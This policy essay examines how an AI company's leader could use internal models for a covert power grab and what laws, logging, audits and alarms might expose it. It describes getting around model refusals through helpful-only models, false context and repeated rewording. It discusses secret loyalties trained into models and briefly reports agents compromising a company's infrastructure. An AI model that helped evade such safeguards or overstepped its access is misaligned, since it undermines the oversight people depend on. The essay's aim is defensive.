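In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment secretly fixed their prices. Geis's *White Collar Crime* describes several vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse standing in a Philadelphia courtroom in February 1961. The case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, according to Open Science ASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, which summarises a 1993 study by the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner.

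Baker and Faulkner compared three of the conspiracies by how much information their members had to process. Having few links between members helps keep a conspiracy secret, because an outsider might notice any meeting, and anyone who gets caught can name their contacts. But competitors have to talk to each other to share out contracts, and they have more to discuss when the product is complicated. Baker and Faulkner found that the need for secrecy shaped these networks more than efficiency did, though the amount of information mattered too.

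*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a mathematical model of this trade-off, which scores a network by multiplying how well information moves through it by how likely it is to stay hidden. A perfectly hidden group whose members can't communicate therefore scores zero. The best arrangement is for everyone to talk to everyone if the risk of detection is low, but it can be better for everyone to talk only to one coordinator if outsiders might intercept messages. Ten people need 45 links for the first arrangement and nine for the second.

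*A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) finds that a leader faces a similar trade-off between staying hidden and being able to reach the rest of the organisation, though no real network exactly matches the ideal shapes it derives. Morselli's study of the September 11 hijackers, cited in *Analyzing covert social network foundation behind terrorism disaster* (2007), suggests that groups with more time to prepare adopt more secure structures.

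This research is mostly about criminals and terrorists, who have no legitimate company to work inside, so the networks it describes as ideal are a poor guide to what an executive would do. But the trade-off between keeping a secret and getting the work done applies more widely. On the Manhattan Project, Groves could isolate factory workers from each other, but Oppenheimer needed his scientists to talk. An AI company's leaders would face the same trade-off if a power grab needed new technology and years of political planning, because a group small enough to keep the secret might be too small to do the work.

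### Accomplices that are not people

AI could remove this trade-off. A leader could give the research, coding and planning to thousands of AI agents, which could share whatever information the work required without more people learning about it. With only three human insiders, the chance of a leak in five years is 6% even at the highest p in the table.

Davidson and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, for example. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The next official in line carried out the order, so refusals don't always stop a leader, but these two made the whole country aware that something was wrong.

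AI agents are starting to do the work of researchers and strategists, who are the hardest people to compartmentalize. If agents replaced them, the remaining employees would be those who are easiest to keep uninformed, such as technicians and clerks.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) warns that if companies need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up deciding whether to develop dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them. But it also notes that AI systems produce extensive logs and written reasoning, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept. Replacing a researcher with an agent therefore removes a possible witness but leaves a much more detailed record, which is useful only if someone reads it.

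### How much research still needs people?

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work at frontier companies but had not replaced their researchers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported that AI wrote at least 75% of their new code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day. The company also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

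People still made the main decisions. OpenAI's staff set research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model, and high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. People also had to steer the agents a lot, intervening at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

The situation at Anthropic was similar. According to Globaia, METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent speed-up in the company's research. But METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

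A chief executive who wanted to develop a new frontier model in secret in late 2026 would therefore still have needed some skilled researchers, who would have understood a good deal of what they were building. Bodkin and colleagues add that such covert research would need a lot of compute, and that companies don't let projects use that much without tracking the artifacts they use, such as code or models. A chief executive might be able to waive that rule. An executive who only wanted an existing model to plan a political campaign would not have needed any researchers.

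The researchers who remain may also understand less of what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another said that staff now had to ask a second AI model to read the first one's output. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that when Claude "leads" a task at Anthropic, the person who approves the result doesn't have to understand it. By June, human review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's software development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so the company had a commercial reason to review less. An employee could approve code for a leader's private project and know as little about its purpose as plant operators at Oak Ridge knew about the purpose of their work.

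Colleagues may also see less of each other's work. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. During 2026, attendance fell, one team stopped holding them, and posts in one of the main technical support channels declined. OpenAI thinks agents now solve many of these problems. But a request for help also lets someone from another team see what a project is running, which doesn't happen when an agent fixes the problem.

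### Technicians, lawyers and officials

AI will probably take longer to replace people in some other jobs, such as swapping failed chips and repairing the cooling in a data centre. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could come to cost less than $1, but robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks. AI can draft a contract or prepare a payment, but a person usually has to sign or approve it, and the company's banks and auditors have their own staff.

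Most of these people would learn little about a project's purpose. For example, a lawyer who reviews a lease for computing power may see only the price and terms. These helpers would not count towards Grimes's N, because they can't leak a secret they don't know. They could still discover it if something looked wrong in a part of the business they knew well.

A minister or general who agreed to help a company's leader would be another insider, and might know more about the plan than any engineer at the company. Officials also have their own staff and rivals, whom the chief executive can't fire. A leader who wanted to control a state would have to involve officials at some point, unless AI had replaced many of them as well. But they might join only after most of the work inside the company was finished, and secrecy rules could keep them from talking to its employees.

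### Could the AI refuse?

An AI system could refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will probably be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. They want companies to train AI systems used for research to refuse requests for help with inserting a secret loyalty or getting around security. If all of a leader's models refused, the leader would need people to retrain one, and those people would know something about the plan.

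Helpful-only models are an obvious way around this, since they aren't trained to refuse. Davidson and colleagues also think AI systems are easier to fool than people because they have less context. Someone could give a model false information about recent events, or train it on false claims. A model asked to find weak points in a court's procedures may have no way to tell whether the user is a law professor or someone planning to ignore the court's next ruling.

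A refusal by an AI model also does less to expose a plot than a refusal by a person. If an executive asks ten colleagues for help and they all refuse, ten people know about the request, but an executive refused ten times by a model can reword the request and try again. If the model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%. Copies of the same model also tend to behave alike, so a leader who found wording that worked on one could probably use it on thousands, whereas employees would each decide for themselves.

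The failed attempts would still be in the usage logs, unless the executive had turned logging off. A long run of refused requests about judges and journalists would be hard to explain as ordinary work. Companies could also let a model alert someone outside the conversation, though this would create other problems.

Agents might also expose a project by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, paused some training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. If an executive's private agents had caused an incident like that, security staff would have had a good reason to read the agents' logs.

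## What must companies tell staff and regulators?

When AI agents compromise a company's own systems, as OpenAI's did in July, the company may have to tell the government. Several recent laws require the largest AI companies to report serious incidents and to explain how they manage the risks of the models they use internally. But the companies write nearly all of these reports themselves, often only for officials, and the laws mainly cover weapons, accidents and AI systems that escape control. A chief executive could misuse a model for political ends without the company having to report anything.

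### What California requires

California's governor signed *SB 53* in September 2025, and other states have copied much of it. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must write four kinds of document.

| Document | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
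| Framework explaining how the company manages catastrophic risks | Reviewed at least once a year | Anyone |
| Transparency report on a model | When the company releases the model | Anyone |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | State emergency officials who need to know |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | State officials, and any authorities they pass it to |

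A company does not have to produce a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Its framework must explain how it handles risks from internal use, but the framework describes procedures, not what anyone actually did with a model. The only regular reports about internal use are the summaries, which go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

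An earlier version of the bill, analysed by Stanford Law School (2025) in August 2025, would have let staff read companies' internal-use assessments by requiring companies to publish them. Later amendments made these assessments confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

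There is a good case for confidentiality, since a detailed account of a model's dangers could help someone exploit them. But it means that the people who read a summary can't tell whether it is complete. A state official has no way to know that a summary leaves out a restricted project, and an engineer who has seen the project's chips, and might notice the omission straight away, will probably never see the summary.

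### Would a power grab count?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

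Suppose a chief executive spends a year using an internal model to profile judges, write propaganda and look for ways to delay an election. This could badly weaken a country's institutions without injuring anyone or damaging property. The executive oversees the model throughout, and it follows instructions. The company could therefore truthfully tell the state that it had found no catastrophic risk.

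A more violent power grab might qualify, for example if AI agents attacked the electrical grid on their own and many people died. But the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A leader working with federal officials could try to rely on both exceptions.

SB 53 may be more useful for catching broken promises. It requires a company to comply with its own framework and prohibits materially false statements about whether it does. Suppose the framework says that the company logs all use of its internal models, and the chief executive orders an engineer to exempt one account. The engineer can see that the company has broken its framework, and therefore the law, without knowing what the account is for. Similarly, William Golden didn't have to prove a plot to complain about Yellow Fruit's finances.

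This works only if the company makes specific promises in its framework. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for these frameworks, so a company that wants flexibility can promise less. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties there, and they are small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

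### Which employees does SB 53 protect?

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a safety tester but not an engineer who assigns chips, an accountant or a data centre technician, although Golden and Mark Klein had jobs more like these last three. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, still covers such employees.

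The narrow definition also affects what people can find out. Large companies must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously, and must send the person reporting monthly updates on the investigation. An employee with part of the evidence might learn from these updates whether anyone has found the rest. The law doesn't require companies to offer the reporting channel or the updates to the engineer who assigns the chips.

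The company has to share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. This exception helps an employee who already suspects the chief executive. But if an employee doesn't know who is behind a project and reports only that its chip use makes no sense, the report accuses nobody, so the chief executive could read it and learn that someone had noticed.

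SB 53 protects covered employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. That last option could help two safety staff combine their evidence. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act requires frameworks and confidential summaries similar to SB 53's, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It has no whistleblower section.

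New York also requires large developers to register with a new state office. The office will publish a list of them and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, 2026). Officials will learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have.

The office is new and may struggle to check much. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). New York's financial regulator, which runs the office, has broad power to write further rules, so it might eventually ask companies for more detail.

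Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with their own frameworks. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company must let the auditor see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary. It can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

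An auditor could compare a company's promises with its practice, much as Jack Goldsmith compared Stellar Wind with the legal opinions meant to justify it. The company must also publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. If the audit said that all internal use goes through the monitoring system, an engineer who knew of an account that doesn't could recognize the error. However, the company chooses the auditor, and the auditor checks promises about catastrophic risk, so they might never ask about a small project unrelated to weapons or rogue AI.

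### Could Congress override the states?

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 drafting laws that would replace some of these rules. In June, two House members proposed blocking state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

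A new federal law would not necessarily expose political misuse any better. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July House bill from Rep. Trahan's office, licensed reviewers would assess the largest developers' governance, but the bill keeps the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

Wilson Sonsini wrote in July that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, and that the Illinois law might be more open to challenge because of its audit requirement. In mid-November, New York was still preparing to enforce its law on schedule.

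### What Europe asks for

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Delaney and colleagues explain that signatories must tell the European AI Office how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including its use in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. They must also describe their security measures and protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves.

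California and Illinois require companies to state a model's intended uses when they release it, but not to report how anyone has used it. A general report of past use could also be accurate and still leave out misuse. For example, a company could report that its staff used a model for coding and research, and this would be true of almost every session even if the chief executive had used a few dozen sessions to plan a political campaign.

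The EU AI Act also requires less information about models that stay internal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies must give the AI Office a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. For an internal-only model, the office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The Act probably still covers many internal models, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service in the EU for its "own use" and exempts only those built purely for scientific research. Nobody has yet tested the limits of the own-use provision or the research exemption.

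### What the rules miss

Kwon and Casper compared the EU, California and New York rules with a proposed federal law and found three gaps that affect all of them to some degree.

The rules often leave it unclear when internal use counts. California and New York expect companies to review a model's risks before using it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A company could reasonably decide that a model with six users doesn't qualify, even though limiting a powerful model to six people would be a clear case of exclusive access.

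Models can also change faster than the reporting schedule. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. Each change may be too small to require disclosure under the company's own criteria, but by March the model is quite different. If an executive had a secret loyalty trained into the model in February, the January assessment would not cover it, and the next summary would include it only if the assessors knew about it.

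Perhaps the most serious gap is that regulators don't know what to ask for. The proposed federal law would let the Department of Energy demand a company's code, training data and model weights. But the department would first have to know that the company had a model worth examining, and an internal model has no customers to complain about it. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data.

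Kwon and Casper conclude that people inside a company may be the only reliable source of information about violations. Regulators depend on employees to notice what the official reports leave out, but the laws keep many of those reports from employees. Kwon and Casper mostly treat the company as a single body that knows more than its regulator. In a leadership power grab, however, the staff who write the quarterly summary might know no more about the project than the officials who read it.

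### A template for internal reports

The laws let companies decide what goes into a report on internal use, so Delaney and colleagues wrote a template in April 2026. Companies would use it to assess whether a model or a person has the means and motive to cause harm, and an opportunity to do so undetected. They would make this assessment once for AI systems that misbehave on their own, and again for insiders, meaning employees and contractors with privileged access.

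Some of the evidence about insiders would be much more useful than the rest for detecting misuse by a chief executive.

| | What the company would report about insiders | What it might reveal about a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How much more its internal models help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks than public models do, and whether they refuse harmful requests from authorised users | Little about political misuse |
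| Motive | Background checks, security violations, and how many people it has flagged as a concern | Little, unless someone is willing to flag the chief executive |
| Opportunity | How many people can use a model, retrain it or reach its weights, how many can use a helpful-only version, and how it monitors them | Possibly a good deal |

Suppose a company reports that 40 people can use its helpful-only model, and three months later reports 43. A regulator could ask who the three additional people are and why they need access. It could also ask which actions require more than one person's approval, and whether the chief executive can act alone.

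The template would cover a private helpful-only model even if few people used it, because it applies to any system riskier than those the company has released. If the model seriously undermined the company's earlier case that internal use was safe, the company would have to submit a full update within 14 days. Delaney and colleagues also want companies to explain any evidence they leave out, so that regulators can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

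The section on insiders would go to regulators as a confidential annex that staff would not read, because details of access could help a malicious insider. If the annex said 43 people had access when 44 did, an engineer who knew about the person left out could not correct the error.

Compiling the annex could still help, because someone inside the company would have to collect the access lists and would have a legitimate reason to ask about a model or account missing from them. An engineer who asks the same question now may just look nosy. The template is voluntary, however, and Delaney and colleagues say its section on insiders goes beyond what companies currently report.

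### What companies tell their own staff

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a company's published framework must cover, and informing the company's own staff is not one of them. Companies must notify covered employees of their whistleblower rights, but they don't have to show any employee the summaries they send to the state. Any promise to share a fuller version internally is therefore voluntary. METR read both the public and private copies of Anthropic's August report on the pace of its research and found that the difference between them mattered.

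By law, a company that removes information from a published document must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. Staff can then see that something is missing, and a later investigator may be able to read the original. But if the people writing the document have never heard of a compartmentalized project, they will leave it out without a redaction.

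The companies' frameworks discuss danger from inside the company. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". An employee could cite that wording in a complaint about an executive, since it makes no exception for senior people. The passages that Delaney and colleagues cite from Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's February 2026 policy instead address models that undermine human control or sabotage the company's work.

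When Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it could not yet defend against "sophisticated insiders", it put them outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its security standards. Delaney and colleagues give the example of insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service, so Anthropic probably wasn't thinking of its own chief executive. But staff who read the statement can still learn from it that the absence of a security alert is not good evidence that everyone with privileged access is behaving properly.

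## What would let staff or overseers see more, and at what cost?

Employees who can't learn much from the absence of security alerts need more direct information. Davidson and colleagues want companies to tell a wide group of people what their models can do, how the models are trained to behave, and who is using them and with how much compute. The group would include employees, government officials, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

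### Telling more people

If colleagues knew how capable the best internal model was, an executive couldn't easily understate its abilities. A list of compute by project and purpose would let the engineer who looks after the chips check a manager's account of how they are used. Staff who could read the full model spec, which describes how a model should behave, might notice a rule that favoured the chief executive. But none of this would show what the chief executive asks an ordinary model in private.

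Davidson and colleagues also think companies should give many people access to models skilled at political strategy, so that no single leader has much better advice than everyone else. They think models skilled at hacking should go to defenders first, but that this first group should not include the company's executives or the staff who do the final stages of training, because those people are well placed to insert a secret loyalty into a model.

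Anthropic has adopted part of this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Every full-time employee can also read the unredacted *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists Anthropic's safety goals.

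The reports can be frank. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the August edition disclosed a model somewhat more capable than any Anthropic had released, which the company meant to keep internal, and a case in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Two hundred colleagues are much more likely than a state official to notice an omission in such a report. However, the reports are mainly about weapons, misbehaving AI and automated research, so they could leave out a leader's political use of a model and still be accurate. The chief executive and the officer who runs the policy also approve each report.

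Wider sharing makes leaks more likely. The highest rate in the earlier table on conspiracies was a 4-in-1,000 chance per person per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 readers would leak a secret within a year is about 55%. At the FBI rate, it is about 5%. A company could reasonably refuse to share its training methods that widely. It would have a weaker case for withholding a list of projects and their sizes, though rivals could learn something from that too.

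### Records that nobody can quietly edit

Davidson and colleagues want companies to log how staff use internal models and to compare patterns of use with each person's role. A chief executive who can edit or disable the logs could defeat this review, so the company would need a way to show that the logs were complete.

They suggest a way to detect a related problem, tampering with a finished model. The company would calculate a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and keep copies in several safe places. It could do the same with each day's usage logs and send the fingerprints to a board member and an outside auditor. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal what the logs contained, but if someone later deleted a session, that day's logs would no longer match their fingerprint.

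A fingerprint can't reveal a session that the system never recorded. To find one, somebody would have to compare the logs with the chip records and look for times when a model was running but no session was logged.

Companies can fail to keep records by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use disabled the safety filters and logging on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there without the filters. Since a logging gap that large lasted eleven months, one covering an executive's few hundred sessions could easily last as long.

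Anthropic aims to have "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development. It plans to collect logs of all critical development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training that conflicts with the published principles for its models. This could expose an attempt to train a secret loyalty into a model. But asking a finished model for political advice might not count as development work, so the logs might not include it.

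Outsiders can help test such systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Logs also create legal risk, because a court can order a company to hand them over. Company lawyers may therefore prefer to keep fewer logs or delete them sooner. Staff lose some privacy, and the logs could help a chief executive who is misusing AI. For example, a system that looks for worrying behaviour by insiders might flag an engineer who has started opening a restricted project's files. If its alerts go only to people who report to the chief executive, the system may make misuse harder to detect.

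### Several approvals, several teams

A company could require several people to approve any use of a helpful-only model. Each approver would then know about the request, even if they granted it. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that companies could avoid training general helpful-only models. They could instead make a helpful-only model for a particular safety test and perhaps delete it afterwards.

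Who the approvers are matters more than their number. Suppose each of three approvers would approve an improper request 30% of the time. If they decide independently, all three will approve it about 3% of the time. If they all report to the chief executive and the second and third follow the first, all three will approve it 30% of the time.

In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to make staff justify each request for temporary access to model weights and get another employee's approval. These plans were mainly meant to prevent theft, and an executive doesn't need a copy of the weights to use a model. Technical staff also retrain models all the time in their research, and any retraining could remove a model's refusals. Davidson and colleagues say more research is needed on how to guard against this.

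Approvals would slow down safety researchers, who have good reasons to use helpful-only models, and leaders could cite the delays when asking for an exemption. Anthropic says that once AI can automate research, companies will probably need controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But it lists this as an industry-wide recommendation, which it can't promise to follow unless others do.

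Dividing model development among teams would make a secret loyalty harder to insert. One team might write the model spec, a second write the general code that turns a spec into training data, a third produce the data, and a fourth train the model. Davidson and colleagues want different people to stay in charge of these stages even after AI can do all the work. But each team would see less of the whole, as at Oak Ridge, so a company would also need reviewers who could look at every stage. A chief executive could undo the division by merging two teams, which companies do for many reasons.

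Davidson and colleagues also want a team of testers to try to obtain a helpful-only model and to insert a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company finished building up its internal testing team in October 2026, almost three months early. That team's task was to find ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, which is a different problem from stopping an executive who can order someone to remove those safeguards.

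### Auditors and inspectors

Auditors looking for secret loyalties would ideally see a model's internal activity, its training data, the code that produced both, and the history of changes to that code. In the 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, the teams that could see the training data found the model's hidden objective, while the team that could only talk to the model did not.

Rivals would also want this material. Davidson and colleagues propose two compromises. The first is to let an internal team see everything and outsiders see less, although the chief executive could dismiss the internal team. The second is to let outside auditors question an AI system that reads the data without revealing confidential parts, but the auditors would have to trust that system.

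*Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 essay, argues that outside researchers and auditors should be able to use the same models as a company's own staff. That would help auditors who would otherwise have to use weaker AI than the company's to examine a model. But it would also give more people access to models that the company may have kept internal because they are dangerous.

Anthropic has taken some steps towards outside audits. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on sabotage by one of its models in February 2026, it received five passages that the public version left out. Anthropic has also promised to ask reviewers whether the redactions in these reports are appropriate. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. Someone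 other than the chief executive can therefore start an inquiry, at least into the subjects that the report covers.

Outside auditors still depend on the companies' goodwill. In its assessment of four companies in early 2026, METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships. METR also keeps the companies' secrets. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased models, and they use code names. An engineer who asked a friend at METR about a restricted project might learn no more than by asking a colleague.

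Inspectors with security clearances, as in defence oversight, would depend less on a company's goodwill. They might be legislative staff or government auditors with a legal right to see the company's project list, compute budget and classified contracts, and who can use its helpful-only models. This is probably the best way to look inside a secret partnership, because an auditor without clearance could not read the contract.

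Stix and colleagues propose that companies tell cleared staff and relevant government agencies about a powerful model's abilities and safeguards before using it internally. In return, the government might offer companies energy and better security. The proposal also includes a dedicated board inside each company to oversee internal use.

Inspectors could leak secrets, and officials might use what they learned to help themselves or a favoured company. If the chief executive's partner in a power grab ran the inspectorate, it would do more harm than good. Inspectors who answered to legislators from several parties would be safer, but the members of Congress who knew about Stellar Wind, the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, apparently never told the agency to stop. The California and New York laws create no inspectors of this kind, and private auditors will carry out the audits that Illinois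 will require from 2028.

### A standard list of questions

In a 2026 workshop paper, Charnock and colleagues list questions that every company should answer about its internal models, with updates every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changes significantly. Several questions are relevant to misuse by leaders, including roughly how many people can use the models and how senior they are, what share of the company's internal AI computation the models use, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

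Answers about compute could reveal a company's plans or push competitors to race, so Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. To limit the burden, they pick out four questions for companies to answer first. One is about human review of changes to training, which might help to catch a secret loyalty, but none is about who has access to the models.

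Their definition of an internal model also has a gap, because it covers only models that do important work on the company's own research, development or infrastructure. It would exclude a copy that an executive used only to plan a political campaign.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This is reasonable for a company that expects to remain answerable to the courts, but less reassuring if its leader hopes to control them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly welcomes Anthropic's risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

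### An AI that raises the alarm

Davidson and colleagues also want companies to configure their AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This could expose misuse that no colleague would see, because an executive's request sometimes goes only to an internal model.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a company runs 50 million sessions a week, about the low end of the estimate for Anthropic, and the AI wrongly raises the alarm in one session in a million. It would accuse about 50 innocent people a week, or 2,600 a year. There might be no real plot in most years, so nearly every alert would be false. Many would probably be about novelists, historians or safety staff testing the alarm. Each alert could also send confidential material outside the company.

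A company could reduce these drawbacks by requiring a suspicious pattern over many sessions before raising an alert, and by having a person check each case before anyone outside the company learned the user's name. That person would need to be independent of the chief executive, but the people who review alerts at OpenAI and Anthropic work for those companies.

Leaders could get around the alarm by using a model without it or by blocking its messages. It's also unclear whom the AI should contact if government officials are part of the plot. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says a tiny group of people may end up settling questions like this in private, such as whether an AI should go to the public or the government if it thinks the company's leaders have become corrupt, and whose side it should take if the two disagree.

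### The case against developing AI in secret

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Kokotajlo made a wider argument about AI that matches the best human experts at every kind of mental work. He predicted that a company would keep such a system secret for months, and that only its leaders, security staff and a few isolated teams would know what it could do. A few dozen people would have to work out whether it was safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and a few government officials would decide what to do with it, and could use it to take power.

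He also expected the company's leaders to tell the president. If they didn't, an employee who went to the White House might get the project shut down. A president who was already involved would be more likely to see that employee as a traitor. An engineer looking for independent confirmation might then find that the most obvious officials to ask had already taken the company's side.

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly not to develop such AI in secret. Once their models passed certain tests, companies would publish the scores of their best internal systems and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. They would also publish their reasons for thinking the work was safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public without approval. The model weights would stay secret. He admits that dangerous people would learn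 some things sooner, but he thinks foreign rivals would find out anyway, as when Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

The best reply came from a reader in the online discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, who pointed out that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Competitors could therefore learn a lot from Kokotajlo's measures. They would see which research directions worked, find it easier to raise money, and be able to copy the models through distillation. Another reader answered that requiring every company to publish would have different effects from one company choosing to. Neither knew how much the measures would speed up competitors.

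This reply is a strong reason not to publish test scores or open up the best models, but a weaker one for withholding the disclosures that would do most to expose a leader's misuse. A rival gains little from learning that 43 people can use a helpful-only model, or that nobody can exempt the chief executive from logging.

Another reader objected that openness would only move power from the company to the government, which would take over the project once it understood the stakes. That risk is a good reason to inform legislators and courts as well as the president.

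There has been somewhat less secrecy than Kokotajlo feared. In late 2026 most of Anthropic's staff could use its strongest known internal models, and employees of two companies were describing unreleased models to reporters. But these models did not yet match the best experts at everything, so his prediction has not been fully tested.

### Would a leader simply remove the safeguards?

A chief executive could disband the audit team, exempt one account from logging and take back METR's laptops. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards they propose, but they think the safeguards would still help.

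One reason is that a leader can't remove all of these safeguards alone. A company can't repeal a law, and a government can't change the terms on which it buys AI without the seller's agreement. Other safeguards benefit people who would resist losing them. A board member who receives a monthly compute report should notice when it stops coming, so removing a safeguard can itself be evidence of misuse.

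Visibility helps only if the people who notice a problem have some power over the leader. In March 2004, the White House renewed Stellar Wind without the Justice Department's approval. James Comey and the head of the FBI could see what had happened and were prepared to resign, and the president gave way within days. OpenAI's Superalignment team could also see that it was not getting the chips it had been promised, but its complaints had little effect.

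Removing a safeguard can also look like ordinary business. In May 2025 Anthropic widened an exception in one of its security standards from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders. The company announced the change, and there is no reason to think it was hiding anything. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, at least one of which strengthened outside review. As far as anyone knows, an employee who suspected a plot whenever the rules changed would have been wrong each time.

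A waiting period might help. The Defense Department has to notify Congress 30 days before it starts a special access programme, and a company could likewise agree to give its board, staff and auditors 30 days' notice before it reduced any logging or outside access. Leaders could ignore the rule, but that would be harder to explain than a change of policy.

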